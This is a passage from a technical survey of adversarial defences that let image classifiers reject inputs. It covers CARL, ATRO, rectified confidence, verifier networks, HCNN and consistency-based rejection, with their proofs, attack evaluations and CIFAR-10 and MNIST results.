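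The training target can make a CCAT network reject inputs that have barely changed. When a perturbation uses 5% of the budget, λ is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 and the target confidence for the correct class is 0.64. The CCAT threshold in the original MNIST experiments was 0.85, so a network that had learned its target well would reject a digit perturbed by this amount, even though the change is invisible and the network could easily have learned to label the digit.

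A smaller ρ would make the confidence fall more slowly. With ρ = 1, the target confidence at 5% of the perturbation budget is 0.955, which is above the MNIST threshold. But in the CIFAR-10 ablation by Stutz and colleagues, the thresholded error under PGD-Conf was 72.4% with ρ = 1 and 63.0% with ρ = 10, because a slower fall leaves the network confident over more of the ball that the attacker can search.

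## Abstain classes and learned rejection scores

CCAT uses the largest class probability both to choose a label and to decide whether to reject the input. Other methods train an extra component to signal rejection, such as an additional class, a second function of the input or a second network.

### An extra class for rejection

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) add an "abstain" class to the classifier and reject an input when that class gets the highest probability. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), accepts either the abstain class or the correct class on an attacked image, so the network does not have to reject attacks that it can label correctly. In the earlier defense that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, the network had learned to put attacked images in an eleventh class, "adversarial".

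They track two errors. The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or rejects. The adversarial error is the share of images for which some allowed perturbation gets a wrong label accepted. A classifier that rejects everything has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%, so the goal is to minimise the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error. Neither error has a useful gradient. The network therefore trains on the cross-entropy for the clean image, a small penalty on logits that change quickly with the input, and λ times one of two losses for the attacked image x′:

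$$\ell^{(1)} = -\log\big(p_y(x') + p_a(x')\big) \qquad \ell^{(2)} = \big(-\log p_y(x')\big)\big(-\log p_a(x')\big)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_a$ that of the abstain class. The losses only approximate the adversarial error. For example, if the correct class and the abstain class each get 0.3 and one wrong class gets 0.4, the classifier predicts the wrong class instead of abstaining, and $\ell^{(1)}$ is 0.51. If the correct class gets 0.55 and a wrong class gets 0.45, the prediction is correct, but the loss is higher, at 0.60.

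Attacks that maximised these losses directly during training often caused gradient masking. Laidlaw and Feizi switched to PGD on the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the larger of the correct and abstain logits. This difference is positive exactly when the classifier outputs a wrong label. A second attack starts by lowering only the correct logit and gradually includes the abstain logit. They picked one of the two attacks at random during training, because a network trained against one tended to be weak against the other. The attacks find different errors, some in narrow gaps between the correct and abstain regions and others on the far side of the abstain region.

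The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The adversarial error pools six attacks, all designed to avoid the abstain class. Their baseline, the "margin rule", rejects any input whose label an attack can change within the stated distance.

| Method | Clean: correct | Clean: rejected | Clean: wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
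| Margin rule, 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Margin rule, 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, first loss, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| CARL, first loss, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, second loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, second loss, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The classifier rejects 46.5% of clean images to reach an adversarial error of 12.1%. CARL also has no threshold to adjust after training, and the designer chooses λ beforehand. With the first loss, doubling λ from 1/2 to 1 raised the share of rejected clean images from 3.7% to 30.0%.

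Tramèr's robust risk with detection combines natural and adversarial error in one figure. It is 50.9% for plain adversarial training without rejection, since every clean error is also an adversarial error. For CARL with the second loss and λ = 1, it lies between 47.2%, the natural error alone, and 58.5%, the sum of the two errors with clean mistakes counted once. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether this network beats plain adversarial training on this measure. With the first loss and λ = 1/2, the risk is at least 55.2%, so that network is worse.

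In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that a two-class classifier that can abstain becomes more robust only by performing worse on unperturbed data. This trade-off holds under their measures of robustness and performance, however the designer chooses the region for abstaining.

The drawbacks were much smaller on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, CARL cut the adversarial error from 8.0% to 3.8% while rejecting 1.4% of clean digits, and it labelled as many clean digits correctly as the network without rejection (98.4%). In most settings it also rejected nearly all images of pure noise, although it had never trained on any. These adversarial errors may be underestimates, however. For the most cautious CIFAR-10 network, the strongest single attack produced an error of 9.0% and all six combined produced 12.1%, so different attacks found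 different errors, as with CCAT.

Some later methods, such as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), train abstain classes with certified bounds.

### A separate rejection function

Kato, Cui and Fukuhara's *ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option, 2020) trains two functions, f and r, together for problems with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the classifier rejects x when r(x) is zero or negative. As in Chow's rule, the loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer and c for a rejection, but the attacker may now choose the worst point in the ball. An attacker who forces a rejection therefore causes a loss of c, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi assign no loss to rejecting a perturbed image.

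The 0, c and 1 costs are hard to minimise directly, so Kato and colleagues use a smoother upper bound, the maximum hinge loss:

$$\max\left(1+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(r(x') - y f(x')\big),\; c\big(1-\beta r(x')\big),\; 0\right)$$

The first term of the loss grows when the classifier accepts an answer that f does not support, and the second grows when it rejects. Take α = β = 1 and c = 0.3. If f is right with a score of 3, the loss is zero at r = 1, so the classifier accepts. If f is wrong with a score of 2, the loss is lowest at r ≈ −2.1, so it rejects.

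The function r can reject an input even when f is far from zero, whereas a confidence threshold rejects only inputs near the boundary between the classes. But an attacker can also manipulate r. On a small tabular dataset, Kato and colleagues trained linear-in-parameter models against input changes of up to 0.001. Against changes of 0.01, ATRO with c = 0.2 had an error of 13.1% and rejected 15.1% of inputs, while adversarial training alone had an error of 23.7%. Against changes of 0.1, ATRO rejected nothing and had an error of 55.3%, the same as the undefended model.

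In ATRO's image tests, networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures as airplane or not airplane. Adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under a 200-step attack with a budget of 8/255, ATRO's error was 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a network with the same rejection loss but no adversarial training. The two networks rejected nearly the same share of images (3.8% and 4.1%), so adversarial training probably accounts for most of the gain. ATRO's error is still poor, because if the ten classes are equally common in the test, a program that always answers "not an airplane" is wrong only 10% of the time under any attack.

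### True and rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues aim to reject the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. An adversarially trained network labels about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every attack would throw away many correct answers.

Researchers would like to base rejection on the true confidence, the probability $p_y(x)$ that the network gives to the correct label $y$. This equals the ordinary confidence, $p_{\max}(x)$, when the network is right, but it is low for a confident error because little probability is left for the correct class. Computing the true confidence requires the label, so it is not available at test time, but researchers can calculate it on labelled test images to see how much a better score might help.

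The table shows the result for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. The last two rows give accuracy on the accepted inputs only. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps.

| Rejection rule | Standard training, clean images | Standard training, PGD-10 | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
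| No rejection | 95.36% | 0.22% | 82.67% | 53.58% |
| Threshold on confidence | 98.40% | 0.18% | 87.39% | 57.23% |
| Threshold on true confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.55% | 88.75% |

For the adversarially trained network under attack, rejecting inputs by ordinary confidence raises accuracy on the accepted images by less than 4 points, while rejecting by true confidence raises it by 35 points, to 88.75%. Rejection does not correct any labels, however. The network labels 53.58% of the attacked images correctly, so if 88.75% of its accepted answers are right, it accepts at most 60.4% of the images. With standard training, the 100.0% accuracy under attack covers at most 22 images out of 10,000.

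### The theorem and its condition

Pang and colleagues estimate the true confidence with a small extra network. Its output A(x), between 0 and 1, multiplies the ordinary confidence to give the rectified confidence:

$$R(x) = p_{\max}(x)\,A(x)$$

The ideal value of A is $A^*(x) = p_y(x)/p_{\max}(x)$, which makes R equal to the true confidence. It is 1 whenever the network is right. The theorem needs A to be close to this ideal. For some ξ (xi) between 0 and 1, with 1 excluded, at least one of two conditions has to hold at the input:

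- The difference between A and A* is at most ξ/2.
- The ratio between A and A*, taken either way round, is at most 2/(2 − ξ).

Suppose the network labels one input correctly and another wrongly, both with confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). If A meets the condition at both, R is above 1/2 for the correctly labelled input and below 1/2 for the other. When the condition holds, a confidence threshold of 1/(2 − ξ) followed by a threshold of 1/2 on R therefore accepts only right answers and rejects every wrong one.

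The proof is short. Because the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the product $p_{\max}(1-\xi/2)$ is above 1/2.

1. If the label is right, A* = 1, and both conditions imply A ≥ 1 − ξ/2. So R is at least $p_{\max}(1-\xi/2)$, which is above 1/2.
2. If the label is wrong, the correct class has at most the remaining probability, so $p_y \le 1-p_{\max}$. Under the difference condition, R is at most $p_y + p_{\max}\,\xi/2$, which is at most $1 - p_{\max}(1-\xi/2)$ and so below 1/2.
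3. Under the ratio condition, a wrong label gives $R \le 2p_y/(2-\xi)$. Since $p_y$ is below (1 − ξ)/(2 − ξ), R is below $2(1-\xi)/(2-\xi)^2$, which is never more than 1/2.

With ξ = 0.5, for instance, the confidence must exceed 0.667 and A may be off by up to 0.25. At confidence 0.7, R is at least 0.525 for a right answer and at most 0.475 for a wrong one, since a wrong answer leaves a probability of at most 0.3 for the correct class.

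The theorem depends mainly on the condition on A, which must hold at the input the attacker submits. The attacker can search the ball for a point where both the predicted label and A are wrong, and the theorem does not cover such a point. Nobody can check the condition in deployment, because A* depends on the unknown true label. A useless estimator that always outputs 0.5 meets the difference condition with ξ = 1, but the theorem would then require a confidence above 1, which is impossible.

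Pang and colleagues argue that learning A may be easier than robust classification. They compare reaching ξ = 0.1 to sorting inputs into 20 bins, which they place between CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) in difficulty. Because one model might reach 90% and 70% accuracy on those benchmarks without an attack, they guess that 70% to 90% of test inputs would meet the condition. If the condition had to be guaranteed over the whole ball, they say, the share would be closer to what certified classifiers achieve.

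### Rectified confidence under attack

The extra network has two layers and reads features that the classifier already computes. It slightly raises the time per training epoch, from about 316 to 320 seconds, and the size of the saved model, from 44.74 to 45.27 megabytes. It trains alongside the classifier on the same PGD examples and learns to bring R close to the true confidence. Pang and colleagues block the gradient through the true confidence so that matching the two does not distort the classifier's own probabilities.

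The main tests use a threshold on R alone, because the clean rejection rate is hard to control with the theorem's two coupled thresholds. The results therefore show how good R is as a score but do not test the theorem's rule. The table adds rectified confidence, CARL and ATRO to the comparison of CCAT with other methods, again reporting accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 inputs. Neither attack takes the rejection score into account.

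| Training | Rejection score | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Multi-target attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Confidence | 86.5% | 57.3% | not reported |
| Adversarial training | Rectified confidence | 86.9% | 58.2% | 56.2% |
| TRADES | Confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| TRADES | Rectified confidence | 86.5% | 58.5% | 54.8% |
| CCAT | Confidence | 92.4% | 51.7% | 34.2% |
| CCAT | Rectified confidence | 94.1% | 53.9% | 36.5% |
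| CARL | Margin | 85.5% | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| ATRO | Margin | 73.4% | 36.0% | 32.5% |

Rectified confidence improved on plain confidence in every pairing, by one to two points in most. Under PGD-10 it reached 58.4%, closing about one point of the 31-point gap between plain and true confidence. CARL and ATRO did worse than adversarial training with an ordinary threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATRO, since Kato and colleagues gave an algorithm only for two classes and wrote that extending it to more needs heuristics.

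Pang and colleagues also tried five adaptive attacks, each with 500 steps and ten restarts, whose objectives combine a wrong label with a high R or a high confidence. They report that rectified confidence still did better than the baselines. However, the choice of objective mattered more than the choice of score. Plain confidence with adversarial training had an accuracy of 56.7% under one objective and 52.2% under another.

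A further test measured the smallest change to an image that gets a wrong label accepted. On CIFAR-10 it was 38.6 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 15.0 to change the label alone. For energy-based detection, a baseline that computes its score from all the logits, the figures were 37.5 and 14.7. To be accepted, an image had to score above the median for the training images, a threshold that would reject about half of them. With a threshold that rejected only 5% of clean images, a smaller change would probably be enough.

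The result against AutoAttack is even more flattering, with accuracy on accepted inputs rising from 48.6% to 84.3%. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the classifier only had to distinguish unmodified images from attacks that were not optimized against its rejection score.

### A second network that checks the first

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate verifier network to judge its predictions. The rejection score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class the classifier predicts. The system rejects an input if its score reaches a threshold that varies by class.

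They split the training data into four parts and proceed as follows:

1. Train the classifier with ordinary training on 70% of the data, made up of a 20% part and a 50% part.
2. On the 20% part, compare the classifier's internal activations on genuine images of each class with those on attacked images that it assigns to that class. For each class, keep up to 256 activations that best tell the two apart. Their typical values on genuine images form the class's "activation signature".
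3. Copy the classifier to create the verifier, and train the copy on the 50% part. Seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 look for a perturbation that makes the classifier choose a given wrong class, makes the verifier miss the correct one, and brings the activations close to the signature of the wrong class.
4. Teach the verifier the correct labels of these hard examples and of the clean images, while keeping its clean predictions close to the classifier's.
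5. Choose the best version of the verifier on one 15% part. On the other, set each class's threshold to reject 5% of the clean images that the classifier puts in that class.

At test time, the system doesn't use the signatures and needs only one pass through each network. The classifier is trained normally, so it keeps its clean accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10. The verifier's accuracy is 85.7%, which matters less because the verifier never chooses the label. The system rejected 5.6% of clean images.

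Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector with full knowledge of its score. They collected 1,000 perturbed images that the classifier put in the attacker's chosen class, and counted how many the detector accepted. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 57.2%, against 99.4% for a threshold on the classifier's confidence and 100% for a version of the Mahalanobis detector. The verifier accepted 56.9% on SVHN and 51.3% on STL-10. Its acceptance rates were nearly the same for two attacks it had not trained on. Under a stricter limit of rejecting 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it caught only 21.5% of the attacks.

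With L2 changes of size up to 3, the missed-attack rate rose to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but on STL-10 it was only 37.6%. Image size probably explains part of the difference. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as in the CCAT tests, the L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball. STL-10 images have 96 × 96 pixels, so an L-infinity change of 8/255 can reach an L2 size of 5.2, beyond the limit of 3.

The signatures did not make the method more secure. A verifier trained without them missed 51.1% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, six points fewer than one trained with them, though it was less accurate on clean images. The method's security depended on training against attacks aimed at the verifier, without which the missed-attack rate was 99.8%.

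### What the scores need and what they can detect

The methods differ in what they add and in when the designer can fix the clean rejection rate.

| Method | Trained in addition to the classifier | Extra work at test time | Control over clean rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Nothing | None | Threshold, after training |
| CARL | One more class | Almost none | λ, before training |
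| ATRO | Rejection function r | Computing r | Cost c, before training |
| Rectified confidence | Two-layer network on shared features | Almost none | Threshold, after training |
| Learning to Verify | Second full network, with signatures for training only | One pass through the second network | Threshold for each class, after training |

Plain confidence depends only on how the classifier divides probability among its ordinary classes. If a wrong class has a logit of 8 and the others have 2, the confidence is 0.98 and the answer passes almost any threshold. An abstain logit of 9 would reject it, and a rejection function or a rectified score could do the same, because they can be trained to recognize the kinds of input the classifier gets wrong. But CARL and rectified confidence use the same internal features as the classifier, so a perturbation that gives an image the features of another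 class may make both the label and the score wrong.

Because the verifier has its own features, an attacker has to find one perturbation that fools two differently trained networks. This is harder, but the attacks above still succeeded more than half the time. If the classifier labels 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the verifier misses 57% of the attacks on them, roughly 40% of images are safe. In the retest by Chen and colleagues, adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold kept 50.0% safe at the same budget. The 40% estimate is probably too high, since Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks aimed at preselected target classes, and an attacker who tried all nine wrong classes on each image would get more attacks past the verifier.

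## Rejecting inputs whose label changes nearby, and rejection with a proof

Most of the rejection rules covered so far use the network's output only at the input itself. Other methods also check nearby points. An adversarial example lies close to the original image, so the network may give the correct label a short distance away. A classifier can use the outputs at these nearby points to correct its answer or reject the input. A different kind of training can also make it possible to prove that no allowed change to an input will make the classifier accept a wrong label.

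### Confident errors are rarer after adversarial training

Searching an input's neighbourhood is useful only if we can recognise the right answer. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argue that confidence can identify it after adversarial training, even if the training only partly succeeds. They call a classifier (p, q, δ)-separated if at most a fraction q of inputs have a point within distance δ where some wrong class gets a probability of p or more.

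Their proof takes three steps:

1. If a wrong class has probability p or more at some point in the ball, the correct class has at most 1 − p there.
2. The cross-entropy loss at that point is then at least −log(1 − p), so the worst-case loss for that input is at least as large.
3. If the average worst-case loss is ρ, Markov's inequality limits the share of such inputs to

$$q \le \frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}$$

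With an average worst-case loss of 0.5, this bound is 72% for wrong answers with confidence 0.5, 22% for 0.9 and 11% for 0.99. Adversarial training therefore gives a much tighter bound on high-confidence errors than on low-confidence ones. Other losses are less useful here. With the squared loss $(1-p_y)^2$, for example, the bound is ρ/p², which never falls below ρ at any confidence.

The bound holds for the true average loss and the true worst point in each ball, but training lowers the loss on a finite sample at points that PGD finds. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the bound on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Within an L-infinity budget of 0.03, they found a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.9 for 26 of 300 test images, compared with 277 of 300 for a network with standard training. They concluded, at a 90% statistical confidence level, that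 the true share of such images for the adversarially trained network is at most 18.7%.

That limit is too low, because it allows for sampling error but not for errors that the attack missed. A second experiment used a stronger PGD attack on 1,000 images that the network had labelled correctly. The attack found a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.9 for 29.7% of them. Since the network labels about 87% of clean images correctly, the share among all test images is at least a quarter.

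This attack worked like MaxConfidence, with 100 iterations and ten random starts for each wrong class. The table gives the share of the 1,000 images for which a wrong answer was not rejected.

| L-infinity budget | No threshold | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
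| Clean images rejected | 0% | 10–13% | 14–18% | 24–27% |

The threshold removes most errors when the changes to the input are small. For changes of 0.03, close to the size used in training, a threshold of 0.90 removes only about one in seven errors and also rejects a tenth of the clean images. Thresholding barely helps a network with standard training, even for changes of 0.010, where a threshold of 0.99 lowers the share of successful attacks only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

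Wu and colleagues suggest that the ball of radius 0.03 is too large, since PGD explores only part of it. They recommend training for confident, correct answers within about 0.01 and for low confidence beyond that. CCAT, a later method, also trains for low confidence, but its target confidence starts to fall with any change to the image.

### Moving to a confident neighbour

If right answers tend to be more confident than wrong ones, a classifier might recover the correct label instead of refusing. Wu and colleagues call their method Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN). It replaces the input x by the point

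$$\arg\max_{z:\,\lVert z-x\rVert\le\xi}\left(\max_k p_k(z) - \lambda\,|z-x|\right)$$

where ξ (xi) is the search radius and λ is the price of moving away from x. The classifier then labels the new point. To find it, the defender runs one targeted attack for each class, exactly as an attacker would, and keeps the best result. With λ = 0, the method returns the most confident point in the search ball.

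If the attacker moves an image by up to η and the defender's search then moves it by up to ξ, the final point may lie η + ξ from the genuine image. Confident errors must be rare over that whole distance, so η + ξ cannot exceed the radius δ at which the classifier is separated. With a training budget of 0.03 and a search that goes as far as the attack, the defender can handle attacks of at most 0.015.

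The CIFAR-10 test used PGD to attack 1,000 correctly labelled images towards each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 9,000 attacked images. At η = ξ = 0.010, the label changed in 352 of them. The search corrected 94 of these but introduced 27 new errors, so the number of errors fell to 285. At η = ξ = 0.015, the number of errors fell from 469 to 375.

The right label was among the two most confident neighbours for 99.4% of the attacked images at 0.010, but a classifier that must give one label cannot use this directly. In 208 of the 352 cases, the correct class came second, probably because the attacker had pushed the image so far towards a wrong class that the search climbed to a peak of that class. The attack targeted the original network and did not account for the search, so these gains may shrink against an adaptive attacker.

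### What a refusal should cost

Chen and colleagues argue that a defender should be penalized for refusing an image that has barely changed. In their example, if a self-driving car refuses to classify a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to step in, although the classifier could easily have classified it correctly. A heavily altered sign is harder to classify, and refusing may be the best option. They therefore reduce the penalty for refusing as the size of the change, r, grows, and call this setting stratified rejection.

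They use two forms of the cost, ℓ(r):

- The step loss is 1 when r is at most α₀ε and 0 beyond that.
- The ramp loss is $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$, which falls smoothly from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the edge of the ball.

With ε = 8/255 and t = 2, refusing an image changed by 2/255 costs 0.56 and refusing one changed by 4/255 costs 0.25. With t = 4, the costs are 0.32 and 0.06. An accepted wrong answer always costs 1. The total robust loss is the average cost when the attacker chooses the most expensive outcome for each image:

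$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}] \;\lor\; \mathbb{1}[f(x')=\bot]\;\ell(d(x,x'))\Big)\right]$$

Here ∨ means the larger of the two numbers.

A designer may not know the cost of a refusal when testing the classifier. To get around this, Chen and colleagues measure a whole curve, s(α). It gives the share of images for which a change of at most αε leads to a refusal, or a change of at most ε leads to an accepted wrong answer. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's robust risk with detection, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary robust error, where every refusal counts as a mistake. They prove that the total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve for any cost that never rises with the size of the change and falls from 1 to 0 over the ball. For the step loss it is s(α₀), and for the ramp loss it is

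$$t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

A tester can thus measure the curve once and calculate the loss for any cost chosen later.

### When refusing near the boundary helps

Chen and colleagues then ask whether any classifier can have a low total robust loss. Their construction takes a two-class classifier f* that always answers, and refuses every input within δε of a point where f* gives a different label. The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1. For the resulting classifier they prove that

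$$s(\alpha) \le R_{\epsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\}$$

where $R_{\epsilon'}(f^*)$ is the ordinary robust error of f* at budget ε′. Each kind of failure gives one part of the maximum:

1. Suppose the new classifier accepts a wrong answer at a point up to ε from the genuine image. Because it accepted, f* gives the same wrong label everywhere within δε of that point. One of those places is δε closer to the genuine image, so f* makes an error within (1 − δ)ε.
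2. Suppose it refuses a point up to αε from the genuine image. A change of label then lies within a further δε, so f* makes an error within (α + δ)ε.

Suppose δ = 1/4 and f* labels every image correctly, with each image at least 3ε/4 from the decision boundary. The new classifier then labels images correctly after any change of up to ε/2, and never accepts a wrong answer after a change of up to ε. If many images lie between 3ε/4 and ε from the boundary, f* alone fails on all of them when changes of up to ε are allowed.

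The construction helps only with images that f* protects at the reduced distance but not at the full one. It does nothing for images already within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary. A larger δ protects more images from wrong answers but also causes more refusals after small changes. Chen and colleagues show that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

### Consistent prediction-based rejection

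Their practical method, adversarial training with consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), replaces the exact distance to the boundary with a short PGD search. It starts from any adversarially trained network, and the search needs no further training. For each input:

1. Predict a label ŷ.
2. Start a PGD search at the input itself, without random noise.
3. Take m steps that raise the loss for ŷ, and after each step project back into a ball of radius ε̃ around the input.
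4. Predict a label at the final point.
5. If the two labels differ, reject the input. Otherwise answer ŷ.

The search uses the predicted label because the true one is unknown. The search radius replaces the confidence threshold in controlling how many clean inputs are rejected. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4 on the 0–255 scale, rejected about 5%. The search used 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets.

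Ten steps need ten forward and ten backward passes, and each of the two predictions needs one more forward pass. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, the classifier does 22 times the work of a plain prediction. It does this for every input, including the great majority that have not been attacked.

Some attacks on CPR try to get a wrong answer accepted. The strongest of these picks a wrong class and raises its probability both at the attacked image and at the point where the defender's search ends. Others try to cause a refusal with a small change to the image, either by lowering the network's confidence or by making the two predictions disagree. The defender's search has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues approximate one with BPDA. They pool the results of all attacks for each image.

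CPR was less robust to the attack that aimed at both points than to AutoAttack. On SVHN, with a TRADES network, the attack on both points left 62.9% of images safe, compared with 71.1% for AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 57.2% and 61.5%. When every refusal counted as a failure, the disagreement attack left only 0.4% of MNIST digits safe at the full budget, so an attacker who wants refusals can get them for nearly every digit.

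The table gives the total robust loss, as a percentage, for adversarially trained networks with different rejection rules. "Clean only" means that rejecting a perturbed image adds nothing to the loss, and "ramp" means the ramp loss with t = 2.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255, clean only | CIFAR-10, 8/255, ramp | CIFAR-10, 16/255, ramp | MNIST, 0.3, ramp | MNIST, 0.4, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 9.7 | 100 |
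| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0 | 50.3 | 84.9 | 7.5 | 100 |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2 | 51.8 | 88.7 | 10.7 | 100 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 43.3 | 44.3 | 83.6 | 13.3 | 18.7 |
| TRADES, CPR | 42.9 | 43.8 | 78.7 | 13.0 | 20.8 |

Chen and colleagues report that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This is the relative reduction at a budget of 16/255, where the loss fell from 84.9 to 78.7, about six points. At the training budget of 8/255, the relative reduction was at least 12.8%, or six to seven points. The networks were small, and each experiment ran once with a fixed seed on 1,000 images, but the difference is larger than sampling error would explain.

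The theorem helps explain the much larger gain on MNIST. With a radius of 0.1, an attack of size 0.4 should produce an accepted error only where the underlying network makes an error within 0.3, its training budget. On CIFAR-10 the radius is only 1.4/255, so for an attack of 16/255 the corresponding distance is 14.6/255, far beyond the training budget. A larger radius would help, but the classifier would then reject more clean photographs.

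CPR did worse than a plain confidence threshold in one setting, MNIST at the training budget with the t = 2 ramp loss. Networks can already label most digits correctly after perturbations of that size, and CPR rejects many inputs that they would have labeled correctly.

The PGD search is also the weak point in the method's security argument. The theorem assumes that the defender finds any label change inside the radius, but ten PGD steps may miss one. An attacker can look for inputs where the search fails. The attack that aims at both points does this, but it uses approximate gradients and may have missed some of these inputs.

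### When a consistency check adds to confidence

Simpler checks apply a few harmless changes to an image and count how often the label stays the same. They take less compute than a gradient search but more than a confidence score. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compare these checks with confidence scores. Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six versions of the image: one rotated by two degrees, one with brightness raised by 10%, one with contrast raised by 10%, one with slight noise, one blurred and one compressed as a JPEG file. The consistency score is the average of the share of versions that keep the label and one minus the average change in confidence.

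On clean images, the score was worse than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in every family of networks. For convolutional networks pre-trained on other images, with only the last layer trained for the task, the score had an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality about the logits. Let the margin γ be the lead of the top logit over the next one, and let Δ be the change in the vector of logits when the image changes. For the label to change, the fall of the top logit plus the rise of its rival must make up the margin. Two entries of a vector add up to at most √2 times its length, so a label change requires

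$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

With a margin of 3, for example, the logits must move by at least 2.12 to change the label. The margin is already known from the clean image, so the check can add information only if the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same output. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.515, close to chance.

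The argument fails under attack because an attack corrupts the confidence itself. Kalita and Singh ran 10-step PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks with standard training and measured how well each score separated clean from attacked images. The last row uses the same six changes but measures how far the network's internal features move.

| Score (AUC) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
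| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Confidence was worse than guessing because the attack made the wrong answers more confident than the clean ones. The consistency score also did better than the margin under random noise, by 0.05 to 0.11, since blurring removes some of the noise and shows which answers depended on it. Using this in a combined score required labelled examples of noise, however, and a combination trained on other kinds of image damage gained only 0.002.

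Their adaptive attack maximises the classification loss minus λ times a penalty for instability under the six changes:

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but nearly all kept their original label. Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable but can rarely do both. This conclusion depends heavily on the objective, because the penalty rewards stability of whatever label the image currently has, which at the start is usually the correct one. A large λ therefore keeps the search at its starting label, the same inconsistency that Tramèr, Carlini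 and colleagues found in earlier adaptive tests. At λ = 1 and 8/255, 86% of attacks changed the label and the AUC had already fallen to 0.67. Nobody tried values between 1 and 5, or a separate λ for each image, and Kalita and Singh make no claim of adversarial robustness.

The inequality also gives a guarantee for images that nobody has attacked. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, the designer multiplies the largest movement of the logits by √2, then takes roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a limit. If a new image's margin exceeds the limit, the classifier certifies that none of the six changes will alter its label. The probability that an image gets a certificate and still changes label is then at most 5%. In 84 runs the rule certified 23% of images on average, and the guarantee held in every run. Of the certified answers, 98.9% were right, compared with 82.6% of the others.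 The proof requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images and covers only the six fixed changes, so it does not apply to an attacker, who is bound by neither condition.

### Proving that every point gets the true class or the abstain class

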